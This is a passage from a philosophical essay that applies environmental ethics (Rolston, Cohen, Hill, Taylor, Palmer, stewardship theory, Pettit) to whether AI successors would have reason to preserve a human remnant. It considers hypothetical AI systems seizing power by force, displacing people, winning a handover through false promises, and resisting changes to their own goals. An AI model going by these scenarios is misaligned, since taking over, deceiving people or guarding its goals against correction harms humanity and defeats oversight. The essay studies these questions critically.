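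Finneron-Burns replies that humanity consists of human bodies as well as reason, culture and flourishing. She admits that she must then explain why the bodies matter, and suggests an explanation drawn from the philosopher Bernard Williams. On this view, it matters to us that humans have these capacities because we feel kinship with our own kind, even if it may make no difference from the point of view of the cosmos which species has them. This gives humans a reason to keep humanity going, but AI successors are not our kind, and if they reasoned as Williams does, they would favour themselves.

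Frick's comparison with art suggests a better answer. If someone painted a picture as good as a Vermeer, that would not give the museum a reason to burn the Vermeer. People value the Vermeer because of its merits, but they value that particular picture, and another with the same merits would not replace it. G. A. Cohen, whom Frick cites, defended a general bias towards keeping existing valuable things. AI successors could accept such a bias without feeling any kinship with us, and it would give them a reason to keep humanity even if their own art and science were as good as ours.

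AI successors would still have to decide which particular thing they were keeping. Suppose that foresters replace each dying oak in a wood with a pine. After two centuries, one person says that the wood has survived and another that pines have taken its place. If humanity is a culture that each generation hands on, AI successors who learnt from us might continue it as the pines continue the wood, and no humans would be needed. If humanity is only a biological species, a population that had lost its reason to the Stupid Virus would still count as humanity. Finneron-Burns's combination of human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing avoids both results, and the comparison with the Vermeer gives AI successors a reason to care about that combination, because it is the valuable thing that actually exists. To keep it, they would need enough people, with enough freedom, to go on making music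 and doing science for themselves rather than only listening to music that AI successors had composed.

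## Lineage, distinctness and what cannot be replaced

A species, like Finneron-Burns's forest, lasts only as a lineage, a line of ancestors and descendants. Some philosophers think we should care about the lineage itself because nobody can repeat its history.

### Rolston on stopping a history

In *Duties to Endangered Species* (1985), the American philosopher Holmes Rolston described a species as a dynamic form of life that each organism inherits, embodies and passes on. He wrote that people who cause extinctions do wrong by "stopping the historical flow in which the vitality of life is laid".

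The encyclopedia article *Duties to Endangered Species* (Rolston, 1995), which restates the case under the old title, illustrates this with *Rhododendron chapmanii*, a rare shrub of the southeastern United States. When one plant dies, another replaces it. The species needs this turnover to adapt as the climate or its competitors change. But once the last plant dies, a lineage of many millennia ends and nothing can continue it. Rolston calls this "superkilling" because it destroys a form of life as well as its individual members.

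On Rolston's view, therefore, a builder who digs up the last fifty of these shrubs does something far worse than one who digs up fifty out of thousands. This species-level reason does not depend on Johnson's claim that a species has interests, although Rolston sometimes writes as if species had a welfare of their own.

One objection is that a process can be very old without being worth continuing. The malaria parasite also has a long history, and by Rolston's own figure 98 per cent of the species that ever lived are extinct, yet hardly anyone regards those extinctions as wrongs. He answers that the duty to preserve species can be overridden, for example in the case of pests and disease organisms, but that species are on the whole good kinds, since the formation of new species produced all the richness of life on Earth. The teaching notes *Rolston, Duties to Endangered Species (1985)* add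 that anyone who thinks life on Earth ought to exist has the burden of explaining why it would be all right to extinguish a species deliberately.

Rolston distinguishes natural extinctions from those that people cause. A species dies out naturally when it no longer fits its habitat, and other species typically take its place, whereas human-caused extinction usually leaves no replacement. He compares the difference to that between death by natural causes and murder. He accepts that people have no duty to save a species that is dying out naturally, except perhaps for the sake of other people.

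The appeal to the burden of proof is weaker than it looks, because someone can value the richness of life as a whole and be indifferent to one beetle among thousands. The distinction between kinds of extinction is more useful, but it could also give AI successors an excuse. Rolston's duty falls on any moral agent, though he thought humans were the only ones. AI successors who let humanity starve might say that humans no longer fitted the world and that new kinds of mind had taken their place. Rolston could reply that the successors had made the world unfit for humans, just as people make a place unfit for a shrub when they pave its habitat. That reply would be weaker if people simply had fewer children until hardly anyone was left. If that decline counted as natural, his argument would give the successors no duty to intervene.

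### Cohen on keeping what exists

AI successors might believe they could make something better with the resources a human remnant uses. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, the essay from which Frick borrowed the bias, argues that a better replacement would not be enough to justify the exchange.

*Conservatisms about the Valuable* (Nebel, 2021) quotes one of Cohen's examples, in which someone happily destroys a fine statue because that is the only way to make a slightly better one. Cohen thinks this person mistreats the first statue by valuing it only as a container for beauty, and that we should care about the statue itself, not just about how much beauty there is.

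The philosopher Ralf Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of Cohen's book of that title, puts the bias into symbols. Let x be the value of the existing thing, y the value of its replacement, and Δ(x) the extra weight that x gets because it already exists. Replacement is then justified only if

y − x > Δ(x)

If the old statue is worth 100 and the bias is 15, a statue worth 110 should not replace it but one worth 120 should. Cohen never claimed that the bias was absolute. It would therefore protect a human remnant only against rivals that were not much better. Bader also points out that Cohen does not explain how to determine the bias's size.

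Bader also finds a problem with adding extra value for things that already exist. Suppose someone wrongly makes the exchange for the statue worth 110. The new statue now exists, so it acquires a bias too, say another 15. The owner has then lost 115 and gained 125, so she should be glad of an exchange she should have dreaded. By the same arithmetic, if AI successors wrongly replaced humanity with something slightly better, they would soon have nothing to regret. Bader concludes that giving existing things extra value is a poor way to explain why we shouldn't replace them. He suggests instead that they have a status which others must respect.

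Nebel replies that if something is worth caring about for its own sake, we have reason to preserve it when and because preservation is good for it. On his view, a better replacement does not make up for the loss, because the replacement's good is not the original's. The view also does not give us an equal reason to create the replacement, since many philosophers hold that coming into existence cannot be better for a thing than never existing.

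This works well for people, since it explains why nobody may kill a woman to make room for a happier one. Whether it works for humanity depends on whether a species can fare well or badly. Sandler and Crane doubted that a species can, while Nebel is inclined to allow it for natural kinds generally. If a species has no good of its own, Nebel's version protects every living person from replacement but gives no reason to ensure that any of them have children. AI successors could then comply with it fully while caring for the last generation of humans until they all died of old age.

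Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, raises a different doubt, which is that a thing's history may already be part of its value, as with the pen Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. If so, someone who wanted as much value as possible would often keep old things because the replacements are worth less, and Cohen's bias would be unnecessary. Sass then defends a version of the bias. He argues that destroying an old building seems more regrettable than never building a proposed new one, even if their total value is exactly the same, and suggests that respect for cultural and historical heritage explains this.

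Heritage may be worth preserving even if it isn't the preserver's own. Sass observes that many people would think the destruction of the Pyramids a tragedy, although the civilisation that built them is long gone. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler, however, holds that we have reason to conserve valuable things that we ourselves value, so on his view AI successors that did not value humanity would have no such reason to keep it. Nebel objects that it would be wrong of him to let opera or Slavic literature be destroyed if he could easily prevent it, even though he values neither. That seems right, and it could likewise be wrong for AI successors that did not value humanity to let it be destroyed if they could easily prevent it.

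### How biologists measure distinctness

Most of a lineage's history also belongs to its relatives. If a species of mouse dies out but its near twin survives, much less is lost than if the species had no living relatives. Isaac, Turvey and colleagues (2007), in *Mammals on the EDGE*, devised a measure of this called evolutionary distinctiveness, or ED, to help conservationists set priorities. It starts from a dated family tree of living species. For each branch between a species and the root of the tree, one divides the branch's length in years by the number of living species descended from it, and then adds up the results:

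ED = L₁/n₁ + L₂/n₂ + L₃/n₃ + …

Here L is the length of a branch and n is the number of living species that share it. *The EDGE Metric*, a guide from the EDGE of Existence conservation programme, which uses the measure, calls the result a species' "fair proportion" of the tree.

The calculation is simple for the tuatara, a New Zealand reptile that looks like a lizard. Its line separated from that of lizards and snakes roughly 250 million years ago, and the tuatara is the only living species on it, so this branch contributes 250/1, or 250 million years. The tuatara shares its older branches with more than ten thousand species, so they add almost nothing. EDGE of Existence lists it as the most distinct reptile.

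Humans have closer relatives. The table gives rounded dates for when our ancestors separated from those of other living primates, and approximate counts of living species.

| Branch, going back in time | Length (million years) | Living species sharing it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| From today to the split from chimpanzees and bonobos | 7 | 1 | 7.00 |
| From there to the split from gorillas | 2 | 3 | 0.67 |
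| From there to the split from orangutans | 6 | 5 | 1.20 |
| From there to the split from gibbons | 4 | 8 | 0.50 |
| From there to the split from Old World monkeys | 10 | 28 | 0.36 |

These contributions add up to 9.7 million years, and older branches bring the total to about 10 million. The dates are estimates from fossils and DNA, but the total is not very sensitive to them. If the split from chimpanzees happened a million years later than estimated, the total would fall by only about two-thirds of a million years.

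By this measure, *Homo sapiens* is an ordinary mammal. A score of 10 is above the median of 7.86 that Isaac and colleagues found for mammals, but it is about a tenth of the 97.6 they gave the platypus and about a twenty-fifth of the tuatara's score.

The score also depends on what happens to our relatives. If every other great ape died out, humans alone would represent the 19 million years of evolution since the split from gibbons, and our score would roughly double. Lab Manager reports that Rikki Gumbs of the Zoological Society of London and colleagues have since revised the method to account for complementarity between species, meaning that a species matters more to the evolutionary tree when its close relatives are also likely to disappear.

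Conservationists rank species by both evolutionary distinctiveness and risk of extinction. Isaac and colleagues' priority score is ln(1 + ED) + GE × ln 2, where ED measures distinctiveness and GE measures endangerment, from 0 for species of least concern to 4 for critically endangered ones. Each step up in GE represents a doubling of extinction risk. The Yangtze river dolphin scored highest, at 6.48, and the ruffed lemur of Madagascar scored 5.11. A critically endangered human remnant would score about 5.2, so AI successors that adopted this ranking unchanged would give it about the same priority as the ruffed lemur.

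### Whether culture should count

Giving every million years the same weight may seem to miss what is special about human history, since much of what separates us from chimpanzees arose late in those 7 million years and was passed on by teaching. Isaac and colleagues chose this weighting, but they note that their method could use other units. Researchers have already applied it to languages, measuring branches by how many inherited words a language has replaced, because age is a poor guide to how distinctive a language is.

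Rolston's argument gives some support to counting culture. He values species partly as processes that carry information across generations, and languages, crafts and laws do that too. He had genes in mind, but it's hard to see why information should matter only when it is stored chemically. Counting culture would set humans far apart from every other animal. It would also require AI successors to preserve many more people. A few thousand could continue the biological line, but they could keep only a handful of the world's roughly seven thousand languages in daily use.

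However, AI successors that had learnt from human writing would also belong on the cultural tree, on a branch next to ours. Isaac and colleagues' worked example shows how their method scores neighbouring branches. Two of its seven species, F and G, separated only half a million years ago, but they share the previous 4.5 million years with no other living species. Each scores 0.5/1 + 4.5/2 = 2.75, the highest in the group. Isaac and colleagues would give priority to both, because losing either would leave the oldest line with a single descendant.

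Humans and AI successors might be related like F and G. But if G is certain to survive, losing F removes only half a million years from the tree. Successors confident of their own future could therefore think that most of humanity's cultural history was safe with them. Losing humanity would still mean losing whatever people had not shared or would have developed separately, which might be a great deal.

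### Archives and rebuilt populations

AI successors might try to preserve humanity by storing genomes, libraries and films instead of keeping people alive. Rolston compares destroying species to tearing pages out of an unread book, and a complete archive would meet that objection. It would also address Musk's second reason for sparing humanity, that eliminating people would destroy the information they carry. But for Rolston the book comparison appeals to human benefit, and he thinks there is a deeper reason to preserve species. He wants to preserve a living process in which each generation gives rise to the next, and storing DNA would not keep that process going.

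Frozen embryos are a harder case. A child born from an embryo stored for a thousand years would still be the child of the two people it came from, just as a plant grown from a century-old seed is the offspring of the plant that shed it. It seems fair to say that the lineage had paused. If nobody ever thawed the embryos, though, the lineage would turn out to have ended. Children raised from them with no knowledge of the past would be like Frick's generations who start from nothing.

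Suppose instead that every human cell is gone and AI successors build new people from the stored genomes. Robert Elliot's essay *Faking Nature* (1982) bears on this case because it replies to the idea that a mining company does no lasting damage if it later restores the landscape. Elliot imagines that a council wants to lay sewer pipes where a fragile sculpture stands in his garden, and promises to replace the sculpture with an exact replica. He would not feel that he had got back what he lost. Elliot argues that people value wild places partly for their natural origin, which no restoration can supply.

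Someone might reply that a species is more like a book than a sculpture. Nebel says we would have reason to recover the lost second book of Aristotle's *Poetics*. Any accurate copy would presumably do, but an imitation by the medieval philosopher Averroes would not. If a species is a pattern, people built from accurate genomes would bring *Homo sapiens* back. If it is a particular historical thing, as Ghiselin held, they would be a new species that closely resembled the old one. Even then, one could argue that copying genomes from a file is a kind of descent, because the file came from real people and would shape the new ones much as inherited genes do.

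The only existing attempts are far cruder. In April 2025 the American company Colossal Biosciences announced that it had brought back the dire wolf, which died out more than ten thousand years ago. Its scientists used DNA from ancient remains to guide 20 edits to 14 genes in grey wolf cells, then cloned the cells to produce three pups. Canid specialists at the International Union for Conservation of Nature, which keeps the Red List of threatened species, denied that these were dire wolves. Colossal's chief scientist, Beth Shapiro, defended the name by arguing that species can be classified by appearance, though she later described the animals as grey wolves with 20 edits.

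Rolston lists four ways biologists define a species: by anatomy, ability to interbreed, historical lineage and genome. The company's case rested on anatomy, but by lineage and nearly all of their genome, the pups are grey wolves. Similarly, if AI successors edited chimpanzees to walk and talk like us, few people would say that humanity had returned.

Elliot's comparison with fakes only partly applies when the copies are people. A collector who discovers that his Vermeer is a forgery may throw it away, but AI successors who discovered that some humans were recreated from a file would have no less reason to treat them well. Their origin may determine whether the old humanity survived, but it doesn't lower their moral standing.

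### AI as a descendant

Some people think none of this would be necessary because AI would continue the human line. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines our "mind children". If he was right, the end of *Homo sapiens* might resemble what biologists call pseudoextinction, in which a species ends by changing into another. For example, a snail species' shells might thicken over half a million years until biologists give the later snails a new name. The old species would be gone, but the later snails would all be its descendants. Rolston regards such transformation as part of normal turnover, and he objects to artificial extinction because it is "without issue".

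The whole snail population changed, so no early snails remained for the late ones to displace. AI systems, by contrast, have appeared alongside living humans, which makes them at most an offshoot of humanity. If a new species branches off from an old one and then drives it out, the old species has gone extinct in the ordinary sense, however closely the two are related.

The second difference is in what is inherited. Rolston says that causing extinction is wrong because it stops gene flow, and AI systems inherit no human genes. The case for calling them our descendants rests on culture. But if carrying human culture makes a lineage worth continuing, living people carry it too, and AI successors cannot consistently dismiss in us a feature they value in themselves.

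A gradual change would be closer to true pseudoextinction. Suppose people replaced parts of their brains with machinery over many generations, with each generation raising its children, until nobody was biologically human. Nobody would have displaced anyone. If a lineage can continue through culture, Rolston would have little reason to object.

Cohen might object, since something valuable that now exists would be gone. He also thought that people should accept some things as given instead of reshaping everything to suit themselves. But Nebel points out that some valuable things change and disappear by nature, so we have no reason to make a sandcastle last for ever. Humanity has always changed, and a bias towards keeping it doesn't obviously require keeping it unchanged. Cohen's view therefore gives AI successors a better reason not to replace people than to stop people from gradually turning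 into something else.

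## Reasons that rest on the preserver's character and past conduct

Some reasons for preserving something depend on the preserver's character and past conduct, rather than on the interests, final value or lineage of what might be lost. Someone who bulldozes a wood for no good reason may show a character flaw, and someone who has already felled most of a wood may have to make amends by protecting the rest.

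### Hill on the sort of person who destroys nature

Thomas Hill (1983), in *Ideals of Human Excellence and Preserving Natural Environments*, describes a wealthy man who bought a house with a beautiful garden and a huge old avocado tree. He disliked plants and wanted more sun, so he cut everything down and covered the yard with asphalt. Hill feels that something is amiss even if nobody else lost by it, but he has trouble explaining why. He thinks that plants have no morally relevant interests, that an appeal to God's will would persuade few people, and that intuitions about intrinsic value differ too much to settle anything. So he asks what sort of person would do such a thing. He compares the man to a grandson who feigns devotion to get an inheritance and then secretly spits on his grandmother's grave, which may violate nobody's rights but shows something ugly about the grandson.

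Hill's main suggestion is that people who are indifferent to nature often lack humility. Perhaps they do not realise how small a part of the universe they are. But a critic who has studied astronomy and biology may know this and still treat forests as a resource. One could reply that humility is also an attitude, which the critic lacks because he thinks only humans and animals matter. The critic will answer that this reply assumes what it was meant to prove, that forests matter for their own sake. Hill therefore turns to how people become humble. The main obstacle is self-importance, the habit of judging everything by how it affects oneself and one's circle. To overcome it, people have to learn to care about things apart from their use, and someone who sees all of nonsentient nature as a resource has probably not learnt this.

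Hill makes similar suggestions about self-acceptance and gratitude. People grow, decline and die much as other living things do, and someone eager to replace wild places with artificial ones may be avoiding that fact. Gratitude is relevant because people who enjoy a thing usually come to cherish it, as they do a memento. Hill imagines a keen hiker who says that if all sentient beings were to die tomorrow, we might as well blow up the redwoods. He suspects that someone so little inclined to cherish what has enriched his life would also be poor at thanking people.

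Hill concludes that anyone who values humility and gratitude has reason to encourage the love of nature. He does not call indifference to nature a vice in itself, and he allows that some indifferent people may be humble and grateful. His argument does not reduce conservation to self-improvement, because someone who saved redwoods only to become a better person would still be using them, and so would lack the attitude Hill admires.

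### Whether a different kind of mind would need these virtues

Hill relies on a generalisation about human psychology. To apply his point about humility to AI successors, one would have to show that they were prone to self-importance, that they could overcome it only by learning to care about things unlike themselves, and that indifference to humans was a sign that they had not done so. None of this follows from their being intelligent. An AI system might have an accurate view of its own importance from the start. It might then be modest and generous towards other AI systems and care nothing for people. (Whether AI systems would in fact acquire such virtues is a separate question.)

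*Environmental Virtue Ethics* proposes linking Hill's humility with the virtue of openness to understand it better. Openness may carry over to AI more easily than humility, since any mind that has to learn about the world needs to be open to it, even if it has no vanity to overcome. But a mind can be open to facts about people without caring what happens to them.

In a later paper Hill made the stronger claim that properly valuing nature is essential to a virtue he called "appreciation of the good", not just a natural basis for it. If appreciating what is good is an excellence in any mind, an AI successor that found nothing in humanity to care about would have a defect, however well it treated its own kind. A defender of this argument would still have to explain why such appreciation is an excellence in an AI. For humans, one explanation is that people who appreciate nothing outside themselves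 lead narrower lives and treat others worse. That explanation would not apply to an AI that had no well-being and treated its fellows impeccably.

Self-acceptance would mean something different for AI successors, since they would not be animals that grow old. It might mean admitting that humans built them and that they learnt from human writing. An AI successor that wanted to be rid of people because they reminded it of this would resemble the man with the asphalt. A successor that simply wanted the land would not resemble him, because it could admit its origins and still want people gone, just as someone can accept that his distant ancestors were fish and still eat fish.

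The argument from gratitude carries over best, because humans, unlike redwoods, can be thanked. If AI successors had benefited from being created and taught, killing off the people who created and taught them would be ungrateful in the ordinary sense. It is less clear how much gratitude they would owe to people who built them for profit, or to surviving humans who had no part in building them.

Hill's argument provides little basis for deciding how many people to preserve, but it does count against keeping only a token handful. He mentions a governor of California who defended the felling of ancient redwoods, reportedly by saying, "If you have seen one redwood, you have seen them all." A governor who kept a single tree for visitors would show much the same attitude. However, the argument counts against destruction only where it reveals a fault in the destroyer's character. AI successors that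 badly needed most of the land, and regretted what taking it did to people, might have none of the faults Hill describes.

### Norton on transformative value

The American philosopher Bryan Norton also starts from the preserver, but he asks how contact with nature affects people's values. *The Transformative value of Ecological Pragmatism* explains that, as a leading environmental pragmatist, he declines to take sides on whether ethics should centre on humans. He distinguishes strong from weak anthropocentrism. On the strong version, nature matters only because it satisfies felt preferences, the ones people happen to have. On the weak version, it also matters because it can change these into considered preferences, which people would still hold after careful thought. Norton calls this nature's transformative value. The teaching notes *Ben Minteer* compare it to how a classical concert may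 change what a listener prefers. Similarly, a teenager who would rather have gone shopping might come home from a school trip to a bird sanctuary wanting different things.

The philosopher Katie McShane argues that people who value nature for its own sake can have a deeper emotional commitment to it than anthropocentrists can. Norton, in *Comment on McShane*, replies that her argument works only against strong anthropocentrism, and he sees no reason a weak anthropocentrist could not love natural things or feel awe at them. McShane (2008), in *Convergence, Noninstrumental Value and the Semantics of 'Love'*, answers that her objections apply to both versions. The dispute matters here because people do not readily give up what they love for something that would improve them more.

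Transformative value is instrumental, and humans would have it for AI successors only if meeting humans could change the successors' preferences for the better. An agent determined to keep its present goals would regard such meetings as a danger. Even a successor open to change might get the same benefit from human books or from other kinds of mind, which is Patel's objection to relying on curiosity. If the benefit required living people, they would have to live in ways the successor had not arranged and be free to disagree with it, because it would learn little from people who repeated what it wanted to hear. Norton's reason would therefore secure some independence for the people it protected, but it might require preserving only a few towns of them.

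### Taylor on making amends

Paul Taylor proposed a reason based on past conduct. In *Respect for Nature* (1986), he argued that all living organisms have equal inherent worth and that people who wrong an organism must make amends, a principle he called restitutive justice. The teaching notes *Duties and Priority Principles of Taylor's Biocentric Egalitarian Individualism* explain that greater harm requires greater compensation, and that people can owe compensation even when their project is worthwhile. For example, people who build a library should choose the plan that kills the fewest trees, then plant others of the same species or permanently protect a habitat where such trees flourish.

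If a library creates such a debt, almost everyone owes compensation to a great many organisms. The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette objected that each of us would have hundreds of conflicting duties. One could avoid this problem by limiting restitution to serious harm to beings that can feel. AI successors that had seriously harmed people would still owe restitution, because the principle applies to any agent that has done such harm.

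In *Restitutive Restoration*, Basl adds that wrongdoers must change the traits that led them to do wrong. AI successors that rebuilt people's cities but remained willing to destroy them again would therefore have met only part of their obligation.

### Palmer on harm and vulnerability

Clare Palmer (2015), in *Against the View That We Are Normally Required to Assist Wild Animals*, explains why it matters who caused a need. She thinks we may free a wild deer from a snowdrift but normally have no duty to. Harming someone makes her worse off than if we had never existed, while failing to help her does not. On Palmer's view, everyone has a duty not to harm, but duties to help come from particular relationships and histories. People who breed a dependent animal, for example, must look after it, much as parents must look after a child. In a piece for Rorotoko, she says we have no obligation to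 help wild animals in distress after a storm and floods, but should do something if people caused similar distress by damaging the animals' habitat.

Palmer argues that social and economic ties now connect virtually all people and create duties to help, so this view does not allow us to ignore starving people in distant countries, even if we did not cause their hunger. According to the teaching notes *Palmer, Ch 7*, people also have weak duties to one another because they trade, cooperate and run institutions together. Singer, by contrast, thinks need is enough to create a duty to help when we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable importance. If he is right, AI successors should help people in need regardless of who caused that need, and the reparative reason only adds to a duty they already have.

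*Palmer, Ch 6*, a set of teaching notes on Palmer's book *Animal Ethics in Context* (2010), describes her fullest example, in which coyotes lose their dens and hunting grounds to a housing development. They can't move because other coyotes already live elsewhere. The developers meant no harm, but they should have found out which animals used the land, just as a driver should look around before parking quickly beside a playground. The developers and their builders may be hard to trace by now, so Palmer assigns the duty to the new residents, who benefit from the harm and are best placed to help. The residents need not demolish their houses, but they should put up with the coyotes, restore some habitat and slow the traffic. They should not leave out food, because that would make the animals more dependent.

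### Whether people can owe repair to a species

Palmer limits her argument to the displaced coyotes and their immediate offspring. This avoids the problem about future people that Johnson tried to solve, but it makes her argument hard to apply to the kākāpō. The birds that suffered from early human expansion are long dead, and many of those alive now exist only because of the recovery programme, so it is hard to say that the expansion made them worse off. If New Zealanders owe something for that harm, they seem to owe it to the species rather than to individual birds.

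But people can make amends only to something they can wrong, and if Sandler and Crane are right, a species probably isn't such a thing. Taylor's own principle raises this difficulty. He gave moral standing to individual organisms and not to species, as the teaching notes *Paul Taylor's "Respect for Nature" (i.e., Living Beings)* explain, but planting new oaks does nothing for the oaks that the builders felled.

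Wienhues and Donoso (2024), in *Reparations after species extinctions*, also treat the victims as individuals. They argue that destroying a frog's habitat wrongs that frog, and that the extinction of its species is an outcome of many such wrongs, not a further wrong in itself. After the last frog dies, no group remains to make a claim. They notice that people who wiped out a species would then seem to have fewer duties than people who left some survivors, which could reward more complete destruction. They reply that the debt remains, and that people can honour the dead by restoring habitat for other living things and by building monuments and museums. They doubt that recreating the species would settle the debt, because the new animals would not be the ones that suffered. By the same reasoning, AI successors that had wiped out humanity might settle their debt by building a museum and treating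 chimpanzees better.

Humans differ from frogs in a way that makes this less likely. Wienhues and Donoso cite an argument that justice can require us to fulfil what the dead wanted to happen after their deaths. They doubt that this applies to most other animals, but people commonly want their families, languages and nations to continue. If AI successors killed a million people who had wanted this, keeping humanity going might be part of what the successors owed them. The duty would be to those individuals, even though fulfilling it required the species to survive.

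*Replacement and irreversibility* (2018) argues that moral repair makes sense for wrongs to humans but not for damage to nature, where restoration replaces old things with new ones. That may be too strong, since it seems possible to make amends to a living coyote. But people can plainly receive reparations, so making amends for past wrongs is a clearer reason to preserve a human remnant than to preserve a parrot. This reason comes from ordinary justice, though, and would be just as strong without the precedent of species conservation.

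### Violence, displacement and handover

The reparative reason applies to AI successors only if they helped cause humanity's decline or benefited from a wrong that contributed to it. If a plague reduced humanity to a few thousand people, AI successors would be in the same position as Palmer's bystanders after the flood, apart from any weak duties that came from having lived and worked with humans.

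The case for repair is clearest if humanity declines through violence. Suppose AI systems seized power by force and ten million people survived. The AI systems would have harmed them deliberately, and Palmer thinks humans have stronger claims to reparation than coyotes do, partly because people can understand that they have suffered an injustice. The duty of repair would also extend to all ten million, whereas preserving the species might require far fewer people.

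After a century, the survivors would be dead, and Johnson's problem about future people would return, since the survivors' great-grandchildren would not have existed without the war. But failing to repair a wrong can be a further wrong. If the successors owed a family its farm and never gave it back, a girl born into that family would grow up without what her parents could have given her. She could complain of a wrong done in her own lifetime, and so could her children. Any AI systems that had replaced the ones that started the war would still hold the farm and benefit from the theft.

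Even so, the successors might not have to return everything. Wienhues and Donoso discuss Jeremy Waldron's view that changed circumstances can supersede an old injustice, such as a colonial seizure of land. If billions of new minds had come to depend for energy on land taken from people, returning all of it might wrong those minds. The successors would then have to compensate people in some other way, since otherwise they could escape their obligation by filling stolen land with new minds as fast as possible.

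Economic displacement is harder to judge. Suppose AI systems do every job so cheaply that wages fall below the cost of food, AI-run companies buy up farmland for power stations, and people who can't afford children stop having them. Losing to a competitor does not usually entitle anyone to compensation, as when a baker loses her customers to a better baker, and Palmer counts a setback as a harm only if it is wrongful. But the baker can find other work, and these people could not. The coyote example suggests that AI systems would be at fault, as the developers were, if they could foresee that people would lose their means of support and carried on without providing for them.

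Humans might deserve most of the blame for their own displacement. If companies used AI systems as tools, people did the displacing, and the systems that later became AI successors would be more like the residents of the housing estate. Palmer also thinks that duties to help are weaker when the harm is diffuse, unintended and hard to predict, as she says of the effects of climate change on wild animals. People might therefore have claims like the coyotes', to some land, protection from new dangers and help in supporting themselves, but not to the world they had before. Unlike the coyotes, people would also have worked and traded with AI systems, which on Palmer's view might strengthen their claims.

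AI successors would have the least harm to repair if people handed over control voluntarily. Suppose well-informed people, under no pressure, vote to let AI systems govern and produce everything, and then choose to have few children. The systems would have harmed nobody, but they might still have duties to people because people depended on them. Some philosophers hold that special duties arise only from consent or some other voluntary act. Palmer rejects this view, but even those who accept it would agree that a system that takes on the job of supplying a city's water must do it. The system could perhaps give up the job after fair warning, but a warning would be little use if, after three generations, nobody remembered how to run the waterworks.

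An actual handover would probably not have everyone's free consent. A majority might outvote people who opposed it, or AI systems might win the vote with false promises. People who opposed the handover or were deceived into supporting it could then claim reparations, but those who freely agreed could not.

AI successors that took power peacefully would therefore owe people less in reparations than successors that took it by war. This is plausible, since a thief owes his victim more than a stranger does. But the reparative reason then applies most strongly to the successors that have shown the least regard for people and are presumably the least likely to act on it.

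## Stewardship and guardianship

A role can give an agent a reason to preserve something even if the agent has harmed nobody. A steward cares for something held in trust and answers for it to someone else, usually an owner or a beneficiary. A farm manager, for example, has to keep the hedges in repair because he works for the owner. A guardian has authority to decide on behalf of a being or group and must use it for their good. An orphan's guardian, for example, has to get the child to school because she is responsible for the child.

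A farm manager who sends lambs to slaughter on the owner's orders has done his job, but a guardian who lets someone harm her ward for a third party's benefit has betrayed the ward. So AI successors that were stewards of humanity might treat people well or badly, depending on whom they served, whereas guardians would have to treat people well.

### Stewards of the Earth

The Australian philosopher John Passmore discussed stewardship in *Man's Responsibility for Nature* (1974), one of the first books on environmental ethics. He described a dominant Western tradition in which people may do as they like with nature, and two lesser ones, one in which they work with nature to perfect it and another in which they look after it as God's deputies. The seventeenth-century English judge Matthew Hale, for example, called man God's steward and the bailiff of a "goodly farm".

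Passmore doubted that many Christians had thought this way. The British philosopher Robin Attfield replied that many had, and he defended a secular version of stewardship in which humans answer to one another for the state of the planet. He also holds that stewardship doesn't have to be human-centred or managerial.

In a 1992 essay quoted in the University of Exeter's *Criticisms of stewardship*, Clare Palmer objects that stewardship comes from societies in which landlords left slaves in charge of their estates, so it carries a message of "power and oppression". She also objects that it turns God into an absentee landlord, and she thinks evolutionary science contradicts the claim that the Earth needs people to manage it. In her view, stewardship assumes mastery and encourages people to use more of the natural world. Simmons writes in *What Christian Environmental Ethics Can Learn from Stewardship's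 Critics and Competitors* that two waves of criticism have discredited the model among Christian ethicists.

The objection from history is weak, because a modern trustee can do her job decently regardless of what Roman stewards did. The objection about mastery is stronger. Humanity also got along without AI managers for some 300,000 years, and AI successors that claimed it needed managing would have to explain what had changed. They might know more about people than people know about ecosystems, but that knowledge would not give them the right to run people's lives.

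Other critics say that stewardship is an empty idea unless a creator has appointed the stewards and will hold them to account. Jennifer Welchman's *The Virtues of Stewardship* (1999) defends stewardship on secular grounds, basing it on character instead of appointment. She argues that a good steward needs benevolence and loyalty, and that these virtues move people to look after nature. She prefers virtues to rules partly because philosophers dispute whether reasons can move anyone who lacks the right disposition. Her essay opens with David Hume's remark that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's finger. An AI successor could likewise understand every argument for stewardship and do nothing about it, and even one with the virtue of loyalty would still need someone to be loyal to.

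### Whom an AI steward would answer to

People who look after the kākāpō can say they hold the birds in trust for future New Zealanders. AI successors might hold humanity in trust for later AI systems in the same way. Humans would then be the property held in trust, not the beneficiaries. A steward may usually sell part of an estate to improve the rest, so the AI successors could relocate or reduce human populations if later systems would prefer the result.

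AI successors might instead hold the Earth in trust for humans. That would be much better for humans, because beneficiaries normally have rights. A woman whose trustee squanders her inheritance can sue him. But this works only if the court is stronger than the trustee. A human remnant by definition has no power over AI successors, so someone else would have to enforce its rights.

The people who built AI successors could not enforce their instructions after they died, but the successors might still feel bound by them, as the trustees of an old charity follow its founder's will. This would apply only to successors that had such instructions, and nobody could ask the builders what they had meant once circumstances changed. Oversight by other AI systems is more promising. If several independent systems shared power, one could inspect how another treated people. That would give people some protection,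 though not if all the systems wanted the same land.

Stewardship has one attraction for the humans under it. Stewards normally have to hand on what they received in no worse condition, so AI systems that took charge of eight billion people would have failed if they handed on eight thousand. But AI systems that took charge after a war had killed nearly everyone would have to preserve far fewer people.

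### The kind master

A guardian has to act for the ward's good, so guardianship does not treat people as an estate. It would not necessarily keep humanity going, because someone who raises an orphan well has no duty to see that the orphan has children. A guardian of a whole people would presumably have to protect its future too, if its members wanted one. The more serious worry is that guardianship might diminish the people it protects.

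The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave with a kind master is still unfree. Even if the master never gives an order she dislikes, he could do so at any time, and she knows it, so she watches his moods and tries to please him. On Pettit's account, one agent dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices as it likes, without the other having any control over how it uses that power. Interference does not always involve domination. Suppose a man who drinks too much gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and tells her to return it only at a day's notice. If he asks for it tonight and she refuses, she interferes with him but doesn't dominate him, because she is following his instructions.

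The legal philosopher Matthew Kramer objects with the case of a gentle giant who is far stronger and cleverer than his neighbours and could order them about, but prefers to live alone in the hills. Kramer thinks the neighbours lose no freedom, because the giant is so unlikely to use his power. Pettit can answer that their freedom then depends on the giant's temperament. Both views have some merit. The neighbours can go about their business while the giant stays in the hills, but they would have good reason to object if he took over their granary, however gentle he was. AI guardians of humanity would be like the giant running the granary, because they would control things people depend on.

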